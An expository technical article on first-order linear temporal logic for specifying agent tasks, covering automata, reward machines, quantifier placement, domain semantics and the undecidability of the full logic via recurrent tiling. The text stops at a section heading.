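# First-order linear temporal logic for agent tasks over an open-ended set of objects

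## Temporal specifications and the questions asked of them

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how facts may change over a sequence of moments. It can state that something always holds, eventually holds, or holds until something else does. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and researchers in planning, business-process modelling and reinforcement learning later adopted it to state what an agent should do over time. First-order linear temporal logic (FO-LTL) adds objects and the quantifiers "for every" and "for some", so one can write a rule about every request an assistant will ever receive without listing the requests. No algorithm can determine, for every formula of full FO-LTL, whether anything could satisfy it, so much of the research concerns restricted versions that remain manageable.

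Suppose people send requests to a software assistant, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Req(x) is true at the moment request x comes in, and Done(x) is true at the moment the assistant completes x. The simplest case to start with is a single standing request that can come in many times, such as one for a fresh summary of the inbox. This case needs no variables, only the two propositions req and done.

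### Traces and temporal operators

A trace is a sequence of states π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, where each state is the set of propositions true at that moment. With only req and done there are four possible states: ∅, {req}, {done} and {req, done}. A trace may stop or go on for ever. LTL formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if, then), and with temporal operators, of which ○ (next) and U (until) are the basic ones. For finite traces, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, fix the truth of a formula at moment i of a trace π by clauses of this kind:

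- A proposition is true at i if it belongs to the state πᵢ.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i if both φ and ψ are.
- ○φ is true at i if the trace has a moment i+1 and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some moment j ≥ i of the trace and φ is true at every moment k with i ≤ k < j.

The formula ◇φ (φ now or later) abbreviates true U φ, and □φ (φ always, from now on) abbreviates ¬◇¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0 of the trace. In *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) start U at the next moment rather than the present one, and write ◇⁺ and □⁺ for the operators that include the present.

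The assistant's rule is then □(req → ◇done). The trace {req}, ∅, {done} satisfies it. So do a trace with no requests and a trace with three requests followed by a single done, though whoever wrote the rule may not have wanted to allow the latter. The trace {req}, {done}, {req} violates the rule if it ends there.

The meaning of a temporal formula can depend on whether the trace ends. On an infinite trace, □◇done means that the assistant completes something infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that done is true in the last state, because every moment, including the last, must have a done at or after it. The formula ◇□done is a much stronger demand than □◇done on infinite traces, but the two are equivalent on finite ones. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting □ and ◇ is pointless on finite traces, whereas □(req → ◇done), with a connective in between, keeps an interesting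 meaning. At the last moment of a finite trace, ○φ is false for every φ. Even ○true is false there, so ¬○true holds only at the end of the trace.

### From a formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. It accepts a trace if the last input leaves it in an accepting state. Every formula of LTL over finite traces (LTLf) has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes this result from De Giacomo and Vardi.

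One way to build the DFA is progression, which *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes as rewriting a formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Call the assistant's rule φ. If the first state contains req and not done, the rest of the trace has to satisfy φ ∧ ◇done. After any other first state it has to satisfy φ again. From φ ∧ ◇done, a state with done leads back to φ. A state without done changes nothing, even if another req comes in, since a second copy of ◇done adds no further demand. No other formulas turn up, so the automaton has two states:

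| Current state | done | req without done | neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ: nothing pending (initial, accepting) | nothing pending | pending | nothing pending |
| φ ∧ ◇done: pending | nothing pending | pending | pending |

Taking the formula itself as the initial state is standard practice, and *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) does the same. The procedure stops because progression only recombines pieces of the original formula. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses this to bound the number of states, since n pieces allow at most 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean combinations that differ in meaning.

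Automata can grow quickly even for simple specifications. With k named requests and a separate rule □(reqᵢ → ◇doneᵢ) for each, a DFA for all the rules together needs a different state for each set of pending requests. That is 2ᵏ states, or 8 for three requests and over a million for twenty. Building the DFA also requires fixing the k names in advance, which is difficult if the requests have not arrived yet.

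Infinite traces have no last state to check, so a Büchi automaton accepts a trace if some run over it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Some nondeterministic Büchi automata (ones that may offer several next states for one input) have no deterministic equivalent (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, 2007), so deterministic translations use more elaborate acceptance conditions. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) rewrites any infinite-trace formula into conditions on finite prefixes, so DFA methods apply again, but the resulting deterministic automaton can still be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

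### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the resulting state, so it cannot express a task like "complete a request that came in earlier", whose reward depends on history. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) tracks the relevant history with a finite automaton called a reward machine. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, sometimes terminal states, a transition function and a function that sets the reward for each step. After every action, a labelling function lists the propositions that what happened in the environment made true, and the machine uses this list to move to its next state. In the paper's example, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine changes state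 when the agent picks up coffee and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. If the agent breaks a decoration, the episode ends with no reward.

The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state, and given both, the reward no longer depends on the past. The learner also has access to the machine, so it can work out what each experience would have earned in every other machine state and learn from all of these at once. For example, an agent that wanders into the office without coffee still learns the way to the office.

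*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build such a machine from a formula. The programmer attaches a reward r to the formula, a translator turns the formula into a DFA, and the machine gives r at each step that leads into an accepting state. Several formulas give a product of automata with at most m₁ × … × mₙ states, where mᵢ is the number of states in the i-th automaton. The assistant's rule, □(req → ◇done), makes a poor reward if translated directly, because its "nothing pending" state is accepting and the machine therefore gives a reward at every idle step. In the coffee task, Camacho and colleagues prevent a similar problem by adding a clause that stops the agent from receiving a second reward for being in the office.

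A reward machine can follow sequences, loops and conditions, but it has the limits of any finite automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. Handling an unbounded number of distinct requests is difficult for a similar reason, and first-order reward machines are an attempt to address this difficulty.

### Objects, variables and quantifiers

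Ordinary first-order logic describes a single state. Its domain is a non-empty set of objects, here requests. A predicate of one argument, such as Req, stands for a set of objects, and a predicate of two arguments stands for a set of pairs. Constants name particular objects. An assignment gives each variable, such as x or y, an object. The formula ∃x φ is true under an assignment if φ is true under some assignment that differs from the first at most in the object given to x, and ∀x φ means ¬∃x ¬φ.

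Suppose the domain is {a, b, c}, and in the current state requests a and b arrive and the assistant completes only a. The formula Req(x) → Done(x) has a free variable, one that no quantifier binds, so it has no truth value for the state as a whole. It is true of a, false of b, and true of c, because c did not arrive. The quantified formula ∀x (Req(x) → Done(x)) is false in this state because b has arrived but has not been completed.

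Artale and colleagues define a first-order trace as one domain together with an interpretation of the predicates at each moment. The rule for the assistant becomes ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), which covers every request in the domain, however many there are.

### Five different questions

*Satisfiability* is the question of whether some trace makes a formula true, independent of any particular system or agent. For example, the rules □(req → ◇done), ◇req and □¬done are jointly unsatisfiable, which is useful to know before trying to build an assistant that follows them. Logical consequence reduces to satisfiability, since φ implies ψ exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

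*Model checking* is the problem of deciding whether every trace that a described system can produce satisfies a given formula. If the formula requires that no request is lost, a single possible run that loses a request means that the system does not satisfy it. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (2018) summarises the standard method, which is to translate the formula into an automaton and analyse the product of that automaton with the system.

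In *synthesis*, the task is to build a policy that obeys the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, divide the propositions into those that the agent controls and those that the environment controls. A solution is a function from what the environment has done so far to the agent's next move that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. An assistant can guarantee □(req → ◇done) by completing each request as it comes in. The formula ¬done U req requires that a request eventually comes in and that the assistant completes nothing before the first one. Many traces satisfy this formula, but no policy guarantees it, because the assistant cannot make people ask. When the agent controls every proposition, a formula is satisfiable exactly when some policy guarantees it. De Giacomo and Vardi encode classical planning, where each action has a known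 effect, as a satisfiability problem in which any satisfying trace is a plan.

*Monitoring* checks whether a run that is still going on has broken the rule. Bauer and colleagues use three verdicts: true if every infinite continuation of the run satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. For ¬done U req, the verdict turns false if the assistant completes something before any request comes in, turns true when the first request comes in, and stays inconclusive until one or the other happens. For □(req → ◇done), the verdict is always inconclusive, because whatever has happened so far, the assistant might still complete everything or ignore all future requests. A monitor can therefore catch the assistant breaking this rule, its most natural one, only if the rule includes a deadline or the run ends. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it ever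 brings a definite verdict, and give □◇p as their example.

*Evaluating a formula on one recorded trace* is the least demanding of the five questions. Because the run is over, the finite-trace clauses give a plain yes or no. Bauer and colleagues count checking recordings as offline monitoring, but a complete finite trace doesn't need their third, inconclusive verdict. An algorithm can work backwards from the last moment, computing the truth of every subformula at each moment, so the effort grows only with the length of the trace times the size of the formula. A yes applies only to that trace, so an assistant with a thousand logs that satisfy the formula may still lose the next request.

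### Decidability and cost

A question is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input with the correct yes-or-no answer. A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list its members one by one, possibly forever. Searching that list will eventually confirm any member, but the search may never end for a non-member. A program can list all the proofs in a proof system, so if the valid formulas (those true on every trace) are not recursively enumerable, no sound proof system can prove them all.

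Complexity classes group decidable problems by the time or memory needed to solve them on an input of size n. PSPACE allows memory polynomial in n, EXPSPACE allows memory up to 2^p(n) for some polynomial p, and 2EXPTIME allows time up to 2^(2^p(n)). A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. When p(n) = 10, 2^p(n) is about a thousand and 2^(2^p(n)) has 309 digits.

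Propositional LTL is decidable for all five questions, but their complexity differs widely. Satisfiability and model checking are PSPACE-complete on both finite and infinite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi note that any exponential growth in model checking comes from the formula, not from the system, which is usually the larger of the two. Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. In De Giacomo and Vardi's procedure, translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton takes one exponential, and converting that into a deterministic one (a DFA) takes another. The procedure then treats the DFA as a game. Starting from the accepting states, it keeps adding states from which the agent can force the play into the set collected so far, and a policy exists if the initial state ends up in the set. This step takes time linear in the size of the DFA. Monitors can also reach doubly exponential size, though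 Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential in their implementation by determinising the automaton as the run unfolds.

These are all worst cases, and the assistant's rule needed only two states. But quantifiers put even satisfiability in a higher complexity class. Artale and colleagues prove that for several decidable fragments of FO-LTL, satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete on finite traces, as it is on infinite ones.

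## What quantifying over objects adds to a temporal formula

In ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), the quantifier is outside the temporal operators. FO-LTL also allows quantifiers inside them, and moving a quantifier across a temporal operator can make a strict rule lax. The reason lies in the truth conditions, which combine those of LTL with those of first-order logic.

### Grammar and truth conditions

The simplest formulas are atoms P(τ₁, …, τₘ), where P is a predicate and each term τ is a variable or a constant. The grammar is

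φ ::= P(τ₁, …, τₘ) | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ∃x φ | ○φ | φ U φ

with ∀, →, ◇ and □ as abbreviations, as before. A predicate with no arguments is a proposition, so every LTL formula is also an FO-LTL formula. Some authors add equality between terms. Artale and colleagues need no separate ○, because their U starts at the next moment and "false U φ" therefore already means ○φ.

The truth of a formula now depends on a trace, a moment i and an assignment of objects to the free variables. An atom P(τ₁, …, τₘ) is true at i if P holds at i of the objects that τ₁, …, τₘ stand for, in that order. The other clauses combine those already given for LTL and first-order logic. Evaluating ∃x φ can change the object assigned to x but not the moment i, whereas evaluating ○φ or φ U ψ can move to later moments but keeps the assignment.

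A formula can follow one object through time because its variables keep their assignments. When a quantifier is evaluated, it assigns an object to its variable, and the variable keeps that object as the temporal operators move to later moments. *A logic with temporally accessible iteration* (2008) explicitly requires that assignments not depend on the state.

In an example trace of three moments over the domain {a, b}, requests a and b both come in at moment 0, the assistant completes a at moment 1, and nothing happens at moment 2. The formula ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)) is true on this trace exactly when the part after the quantifier is true for every object in the domain. That part is true for a, since Done(a) follows Req(a), but false for b, since Req(b) is true at moment 0 and Done(b) is never true. The whole formula is therefore false on this trace.

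### Where the quantifier stands

The original rule implies the formula □(∃x Req(x) → ◇∃x Done(x)), but this formula does not imply the rule. It is true on the same trace, because something came in at moment 0 and the assistant completed something at moment 1. The two occurrences of ∃x are independent, so the completed object need not be the one that came in. On an infinite trace, request a could come in again at every even moment and be complete at every odd one while b and a thousand others wait forever, and the formula would still be true. An assistant built to guarantee only this weaker formula can choose the easiest request every time.

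Even under the original rule, a single Done(a) answers every earlier Req(a). If the objects are kinds of request, such as "a summary of the inbox", one completion can again count as the answer to three requests. The rule works as intended when each object is an individual request that comes in at most once. *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (Hampson and Kurucz, 2018) gives a similar condition as an example, that nobody can submit the same order twice. For the assistant, the condition is □∀x(Req(x) → ¬○◇Req(x)).

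The order of quantifier and operator matters in simpler formulas too:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| ∀x ◇Ready(x) | each worker is ready at some moment, perhaps a different one for each |
| ◇∀x Ready(x) | at some single moment all the workers are ready |
| □∃x Ready(x) | at every moment at least one worker is ready |
| ∃x □Ready(x) | one particular worker is ready at every moment |

The second formula implies the first, and the fourth implies the third. Neither converse holds, and two workers who are ready at alternate moments are a counterexample to both.

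Quantifiers can also appear at several depths. Artale and colleagues give the example

∀x(Reviewer(x) → ◇□∀y(Submission(y) ∧ reviews(x, y) → ◇Evaluated(y))).

Here the first quantifier ranges over reviewers at moment 0 and the second ranges over submissions at some later moment, so the formula covers submissions that a reviewer takes on long after the start. On a finite trace, it reduces to requiring that, at the last moment, every submission the reviewer has satisfies Evaluated. If Evaluated is true only at the moment of evaluation, a reviewer who finished early fails this condition. The predicate has to stay true afterwards for the formula to match what a conference organiser would want.

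Variables range over objects and never over moments, which limits what even the full logic can express. In *On Finite Domains in First-Order Linear Temporal Logic*, Kuperberg, Brunel and Chemouil (2016) recall Hans Kamp's 1968 result that no FO-LTL formula can express that a predicate holds of exactly the same objects at two different moments. For instance, no formula can express that the assistant's backlog returns to exactly what it was before. The limit also applies to finite domains, but there it needs a different example, because with finitely many objects and infinite time the backlog can take only finitely many values and the statement is trivially true. Kuperberg and colleagues therefore use the statement that the predicate holds of the same objects at one moment, at some later moment and at the moment right after that.

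### Which objects exist, and when

So far a trace has had one domain for all its moments. Letting the domain grow may seem more natural for a stream of requests. In general, each moment t has its own domain Dₜ, and a quantifier evaluated at t ranges over Dₜ. Hampson and Kurucz call the domains *constant* if they are all equal, *expanding* if objects may appear but never disappear, and *decreasing* if objects may disappear but never appear. If both can happen, the domains are *varying*.

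Whether the domain is constant or expanding affects the assistant's rule. Suppose the domain is {a} at moment 0 and {a, b} from moment 1 onwards, and b is requested at moment 1 but never completed. The rule ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)) is still true at moment 0 as long as the assistant deals with a, because the quantifier ranges over {a} only. With an expanding domain, the rule should therefore be □∀x(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)), which quantifies over the current domain at every moment and so covers b. With a constant domain, the two formulas are equivalent.

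The general principle behind this example is the Barcan formula, which logicians name after Ruth Barcan Marcus:

∀x □P(x) → □∀x P(x).

The Barcan formula, ∀x □P(x) → □∀x P(x), can fail when new objects appear, because P may always hold of everything that exists now but not of a new object. The converse Barcan formula, □∀x P(x) → ∀x □P(x), can fail when objects disappear, because P may hold of everything that still exists but not of an object that has gone. Konev, Degtyarev and colleagues, in *Characterising Finite Domains in Monodic First-Order Temporal Logic*, describe the two as axioms that constrain the domain. The first prevents the domain from growing, the second prevents it from shrinking, and both together keep it constant.

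A simple translation makes it possible to work with constant domains throughout. Take one large domain containing every object that ever exists, and add a new predicate E(x), meaning "x exists now". Then replace each ∃x φ by ∃x(E(x) ∧ φ) and each ∀x φ by ∀x(E(x) → φ). For expanding domains, add ∃x E(x), so that the first domain is not empty, and □∀x(E(x) → □E(x)), so that nothing disappears. The original formula is satisfiable over expanding domains exactly when the new one is satisfiable over constant domains. Under this translation the two versions of the assistant's rule become

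- ∀x(E(x) → □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x))), which covers the requests that exist at the start, and
- □∀x(E(x) → (Req(x) → ◇Done(x))), which covers each request from the moment it exists.

For decreasing domains, the translation adds the condition □∀x(◇E(x) → E(x)), along with □∃x E(x) to keep every domain non-empty. It must also adjust the temporal operators, because the object that x stands for may no longer exist at the later moment. Hampson and Kurucz count ◇φ as true of an object only if φ comes true while the object still exists, so their translation puts E(x) inside the ◇ too.

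*Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* notes that, for expanding domains, the translation increases the size of a formula only polynomially. Artale and colleagues therefore treat the constant domain as the most general choice. However, a problem can be strictly harder over constant domains than over expanding ones. Hampson and Kurucz study a one-variable logic that can express "some other object" as well as "some object". On finite traces, satisfiability for this logic is undecidable over constant domains but decidable over expanding ones, although the decision procedure can take an extremely long time.

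### Rigid and non-rigid names

Constants, like variables, raise the question of whether a name keeps its object as time passes. *Monodic temporal resolution* requires constants to be rigid, so that c names the same object at every moment. Artale and colleagues also require this. Predicates such as Req and Done are normally non-rigid because they describe things that change. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante mark every symbol as rigid or non-rigid in *First-Order Automata*, so a relation between requests and their senders could stay fixed while Done changes.

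"Request number 7" is a natural rigid name, and "the newest request" is a natural non-rigid one. Let the constant newest stand for the latter. The formula ◇Done(newest) is true if, at some moment from now on, the assistant completes whatever request is newest at that moment. It promises nothing to the request that is newest now. For that one has to write

∃x(x = newest ∧ ◇Done(x)),

which first fixes the object and then follows it. This works because variables are rigid even when names are not.

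*Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (Artale, Hampson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern to say of the planet between Mercury and Earth that it is Venus. It also allows names that refer to nothing, such as "Vulcan", a planet that astronomers once expected to find inside Mercury's orbit. An atom containing such a name is false. It is sensible to treat Done(newest) the same way before the first request comes in.

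A predicate that holds of at most one object at each moment, here Newest(x), can replace a non-rigid constant. The "at most one" condition is a form of counting, and it makes reasoning harder. With non-rigid constants, even the one-variable fragment of FO-LTL is undecidable on infinite traces, whether the domain is constant or expanding. A specification that uses phrases like "the current request" or "the latest message" may therefore fall outside the decidable part of the logic even if it looks simple.

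### What it costs to list the objects

If the domain is finite and known in advance, quantifiers are only a shorthand. Kuperberg and colleagues replace ∃x φ with a disjunction that has one copy of φ for each object, and ∀x φ with the corresponding conjunction. Atoms such as Done(a) become propositions, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula. Its length grows in proportion to |φ| · |D|ʳ, where |φ| is the length of the original formula, |D| is the number of objects and r is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. The assistant's rule has r = 1, so 20 requests give 20 copies. A rule with three nested quantifiers over the same 20 objects gives 8,000 copies.

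The automaton grows much faster than the formula. On finite traces, the smallest DFA for ∀x □(Req(x) → ◇Done(x)) over n objects has 2ⁿ states, one for each set of pending requests. The same is true when each request is named and has its own rule.

To see why, let S and T be any two different sets of requests, labeled so that S contains a request a that T lacks. One trace begins with a state in which exactly the requests in S arrive, and another begins with a state in which exactly the requests in T arrive. The assistant completes nothing in either state. Both traces then continue with a state in which the assistant completes exactly the requests in T and no new ones arrive. The trace that began with T satisfies the rule, but the trace that began with S violates it because a is still pending at the end. A DFA that was in the same state after both beginnings would accept both traces or reject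 both, so the DFA must be in a different state after each. This holds for every pair of sets, so the DFA has at least as many states as there are sets, namely 2ⁿ.

2ⁿ states are enough, because the automaton can use one state for each possible set of pending requests. From state P, if the requests in R come in and the assistant completes those in C, the automaton moves to (P ∪ R) \ C. The empty set is the start state and the only accepting state.

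That makes 1,048,576 states for 20 requests and more than a billion for 30. Nondeterminism does not reduce this number. Suppose a nondeterministic automaton accepted both "S comes in, then the assistant completes S" and "T comes in, then the assistant completes T" through the same intermediate state. It would then also accept "S comes in, then the assistant completes T" and "T comes in, then the assistant completes S". Since S and T differ, at least one of these leaves a request pending.

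The size is a problem for methods that write out the whole automaton, as the usual procedures for synthesis and for building reward machines do. A program that only follows one run can store the current pending set in n bits. The automata of Geatti and colleagues carry this idea over to first-order logic. In their model a state is itself a collection of objects with predicates on them, and first-order sentences describe how a run may start, continue and end. The assistant's rule needs one extra predicate, Pending, and three sentences:

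- At the start, ∀x ¬Pending(x).
- At each step, ∀x(Pending′(x) ↔ ((Pending(x) ∨ Req(x)) ∧ ¬Done(x))), where Pending′ is the value of Pending in the next state.
- At the end, ∀x ¬Pending(x).

The description is the same whether there are three requests, 20 or infinitely many. But the automaton may have infinitely many states, and no algorithm can determine for every such automaton whether it accepts at least one trace.

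### A formula that no finite list can satisfy

Listing the objects also presupposes that some finite list is long enough. Kuperberg and colleagues give a short formula for which none is. With New as the predicate, it is

□∃x(New(x) ∧ ○□¬New(x)).

The formula uses one variable and a one-place predicate, New, and is true when at every moment some object is new and will never be new again. In any infinite trace that satisfies it, we can choose such an object xᵢ for each moment i. If xᵢ and xⱼ were the same object for some i < j, that object would be new at moment j, which contradicts its never being new after moment i. The xᵢ are therefore all different, so the domain is infinite. The formula is satisfiable, for example when the objects are the natural numbers and New holds of each number n only at moment n.

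On finite traces the formula is unsatisfiable only because ○φ is false at the last moment, whatever φ is. Replacing ○□¬New(x) with ¬○◇New(x) fixes this without changing the formula's meaning on infinite traces. A trace with m moments then needs at least m objects, so although finitely many objects are enough for any one trace, no fixed number is enough for all of them.

Ordinary requirements on a long-running assistant have the same effect. The formula □◇∃x Req(x) means that requests never stop coming, and the earlier condition □∀x(Req(x) → ¬○◇Req(x)) means that no request comes in twice. On an infinite trace, both can hold only if there are infinitely many requests, by the same argument. Konev and colleagues use a close variant, in which something comes in at every moment, as their example of a formula that has no model with a finite domain.

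The assistant's rule alone has no such effect, since a domain with one object can satisfy it. Kuperberg and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. It applies to formulas that have no existential quantifiers except at the very front, once all negations have been moved inwards so that they apply only to atoms. If such a formula is satisfiable, it is satisfiable with at most as many objects as it has leading existential quantifiers and constants, or with one object if it has neither.

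To force infinity, a formula therefore needs an ∃ further in. It need not be inside a temporal operator, however. Another of their examples is, in essence,

∀x∃y((P(x) ∧ P(y)) U (¬P(x) ∧ P(y))).

If P means "pending", the formula is true when every request stays pending until it eventually stops, and at that moment another request that has been pending all along still is. This requires infinitely many requests, because in a finite set no request would stay pending longer than the last ones to stop. The backlog never empties, even though every request eventually leaves it.

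An infinite domain is sometimes the wrong model. Konev and colleagues, whose objects are processes in a distributed system, note that many fault-tolerant protocols are correct for every finite number of processes but not for infinitely many. They therefore add conditions, true on every infinite trace with a finite domain, stating that if a property never holds of the same object twice, then eventually it holds of no object. For the property New(x) ∧ ○□¬New(x), this condition contradicts the formula that forces infinitely many objects.

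## Why full first-order temporal logic is undecidable

A formula without temporal operators concerns only moment 0, so FO-LTL contains all of ordinary first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which first-order formulas are satisfiable, so no algorithm can decide which FO-LTL formulas are satisfiable either.

Satisfiability in FO-LTL remains undecidable even if formulas may use only unary predicates and only two variables. In ordinary first-order logic, either restriction alone makes satisfiability decidable, as Rybakov and Shkatov (2021) recall in *Algorithmic properties of first-order modal logics of linear Kripke frames*. Even under both restrictions, no proof system can prove every valid FO-LTL formula, whereas ordinary first-order logic has had complete proof systems since Kurt Gödel's work around 1930. The extra difficulty comes from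 letting quantifiers and temporal operators interact freely, which the usual proof uses to make a trace behave like an infinite two-dimensional grid.

### The recurrent tiling problem

A tile here is a square with a fixed orientation and a colour on each of its four edges. There are finitely many tile types and an unlimited supply of each. The grid has a first column and a bottom row, and extends forever to the right and upwards. The task is to put a tile on every cell so that touching edges have the same colour.

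The recurrent version of the problem adds the condition that one chosen type, tile 0, appears infinitely often in the first column. It therefore asks whether there is a function f, giving the tile type f(n, m) in column n and row m, such that for all n and m:

- the right edge of f(n, m) has the same colour as the left edge of f(n+1, m),
- the top edge of f(n, m) has the same colour as the bottom edge of f(n, m+1), and
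- f(0, k) is tile 0 for infinitely many k.

Suppose there are two tile types, both with grey left and right edges. Tile 0 has a white bottom and a black top, and tile 1 has a black bottom and a white top. Rows of tile 0 and rows of tile 1 can alternate forever, which gives a recurrent tiling. If we change the top of tile 1 to black, we can still tile the grid, for instance by using tile 1 everywhere. But no tile now has the white top that tile 0 needs beneath it, so tile 0 can appear only in the bottom row and no tiling is recurrent.

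### Writing the grid as a trace

To turn a set of tile types into a formula, let the objects be columns and the moments be rows. For each tile type t, a unary predicate Pₜ(x) is true at moment m if column x has a tile of type t in row m. A binary predicate R(x, y) means that y is the column to the right of x. The formulas also use three abbreviations for finite combinations of atoms. One(x) means that exactly one of the Pₜ(x) is true, Aboveₜ(x) means that x has one of the types that fit on top of t, and Besideₜ(y) means that y has one of the types that fit to the right of t.

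The formula is a conjunction of the following conditions, with one copy for each tile type t where t appears:

| Conjunct | What it requires |
|---|---|
| □∀x One(x) | each object carries exactly one tile at each moment |
| □∀x(Pₜ(x) → ○Aboveₜ(x)) | the next tile of an object fits on top of its present one |
| ∀x∃y R(x, y) | each object has a neighbour at the start |
| □∀x∀y(R(x, y) ∧ Pₜ(x) → Besideₜ(y)) | the tiles of neighbours fit together |
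| □∀x∀y(R(x, y) → ○R(x, y)) | neighbours remain neighbours |
| ∃x □◇P₀(x) | some object carries tile 0 infinitely often |

This encoding simplifies the one in Rybakov and Shkatov's *Undecidability of QLTL and QCTL with two variables and one monadic predicate* (2021), which calls FO-LTL "QLTL". Their encoding resembles an earlier one in Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev's *Decidable fragments of first-order temporal logics* (2000).

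The formula is satisfiable exactly when a recurrent tiling exists. Suppose first that some infinite trace satisfies it. The last conjunct gives an object a₀ that carries tile 0 infinitely often. Since every object has a neighbour at moment 0, we can choose a neighbour a₁ of a₀, then a neighbour a₂ of a₁, and so on forever. Let f(n, m) be the tile type that aₙ carries at moment m. Tiles match vertically because successive tiles of each object fit together. They match horizontally because aₙ₊₁ remains a neighbour of aₙ at every moment, and neighbours' tiles fit together. Tile 0 recurs in column 0 by the choice of a₀.

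Conversely, a recurrent tiling f gives a trace that satisfies all the conjuncts. The domain is the natural numbers, R holds of exactly the pairs (n, n+1) at every moment, and object n carries tile f(n, m) at moment m.

The chosen objects need not all be different. In the example with alternating rows, a single object a with R(a, a) is enough, because every column is the same. The proof also works when the domain can grow, because a₀, a₁, a₂ and the rest already exist at moment 0 and objects added later don't affect the argument.

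### Two objects carried through time

The grid depends on R persisting over time. Without persistence, a might have b as a neighbour at moment 0 and no neighbour afterwards. Strengthening the neighbour condition to □∀x∃y R(x, y) would guarantee a neighbour at every moment, but a's neighbour could still be b at one moment and c at the next. Each row would then contain matching pairs of tiles, but the pairs would differ from row to row and would not form a grid.

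Persistence is also the only conjunct that puts two free variables under a temporal operator. In ○Aboveₜ(x) and □◇P₀(x), only x is free, and the □ at the front of the other conjuncts applies to formulas with no free variables. In ○R(x, y), both x and y are free, so evaluating the formula requires tracking a pair of objects from one moment to the next. The monodic fragment, which Hodkinson and colleagues introduced in the same paper, excludes formulas with more than one free variable under a temporal operator.

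An ordinary specification can contain such a condition. If Assigned(x, y) means that request x belongs to worker y, then □∀x∀y(Assigned(x, y) → ○Assigned(x, y)) is the rule that a request stays with the worker who took it on. This rule is easy to satisfy by itself, for example with a trace in which no request is ever assigned. But a language that allows such conditions along with the other conjuncts can encode every tiling problem, so no algorithm can decide, for every formula in the language, whether it is satisfiable.

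### Σ¹₁-hardness and the absence of a complete proof system

Some undecidable problems are much harder than others. The halting problem is to decide whether there is a number of steps after which a given program stops. Another program can confirm a "yes" by trying one number after another, but it may search forever if the answer is "no".

A problem belongs to the class Σ¹₁ (read "sigma one one") if it asks "is there a *set or function* of natural numbers with this property?", where the property may quantify over numbers but not over further sets or functions. Recurrent tiling has this form, with f as the function. The condition "tile 0 appears infinitely often" means that for every k there is an m > k with f(0, m) equal to tile 0. There are uncountably many candidates for f, so a program cannot try them one by one.

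David Harel proved in 1986 that recurrent tiling is complete for Σ¹₁, which means that an algorithm can translate every problem in the class into a question about tiles. His proof maps nondeterministic Turing machines to sets of tile types. The encoding above translates tilings into formulas, so satisfiability in FO-LTL is Σ¹₁-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in Σ¹₁. Validity is hard for the complementary class Π¹₁, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

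The recurrence condition makes the problem this hard. Without it, a set of tile types that cannot cover the infinite grid also cannot cover some finite square. A program can find that square by trying larger and larger ones, since each has only finitely many possible tilings. It can therefore confirm that the grid has no tiling, though it cannot always confirm that one exists. Plain tiling is enough to prove undecidability, but not to rule out a complete proof system. Once tile 0 has to recur, a set of tile types can cover every finite square and still have no solution. In the example with two black tops, every finite square has a tiling, even one with tile 0 in its bottom row, and the failure appears only in the infinite column.

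Full first-order temporal logic therefore has no sound and complete proof system, because such a system would make the valid formulas recursively enumerable. If φ is the formula for a given set of tile types, then ¬φ is valid exactly when those types have no recurrent tiling. The collection of tile sets with no recurrent tiling would then be recursively enumerable too, but it is Π¹₁-complete, and no Π¹₁-complete set is recursively enumerable. Even a program with access to correct answers about the halting problem couldn't decide a Π¹₁-complete problem.

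The satisfiable formulas are not recursively enumerable either. Any prover for full FO-LTL will therefore fail to refute some unsatisfiable formulas and fail to find models for some satisfiable ones. Konev, Wolter and Zakharyaschev note in *Temporal logics over transitive states* that the full logic lacks even a semi-decision procedure, meaning a procedure that halts on every valid formula but may run forever on others.

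Satisfiability is also no harder than recurrent tiling. Any satisfiable formula is satisfied by a trace with a countable domain, and a single set of natural numbers can encode such a trace, so satisfiability has the form that defines Σ¹₁. This agrees with Merz's *Decidability and Incompleteness Results for First-Order Temporal Logics of Linear Time* (1992), which gives validity as Π¹₁-complete for logics whose predicates may change over time. Rybakov and Shkatov (2021) were not aware of an upper bound.

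### Two variables and one unary predicate

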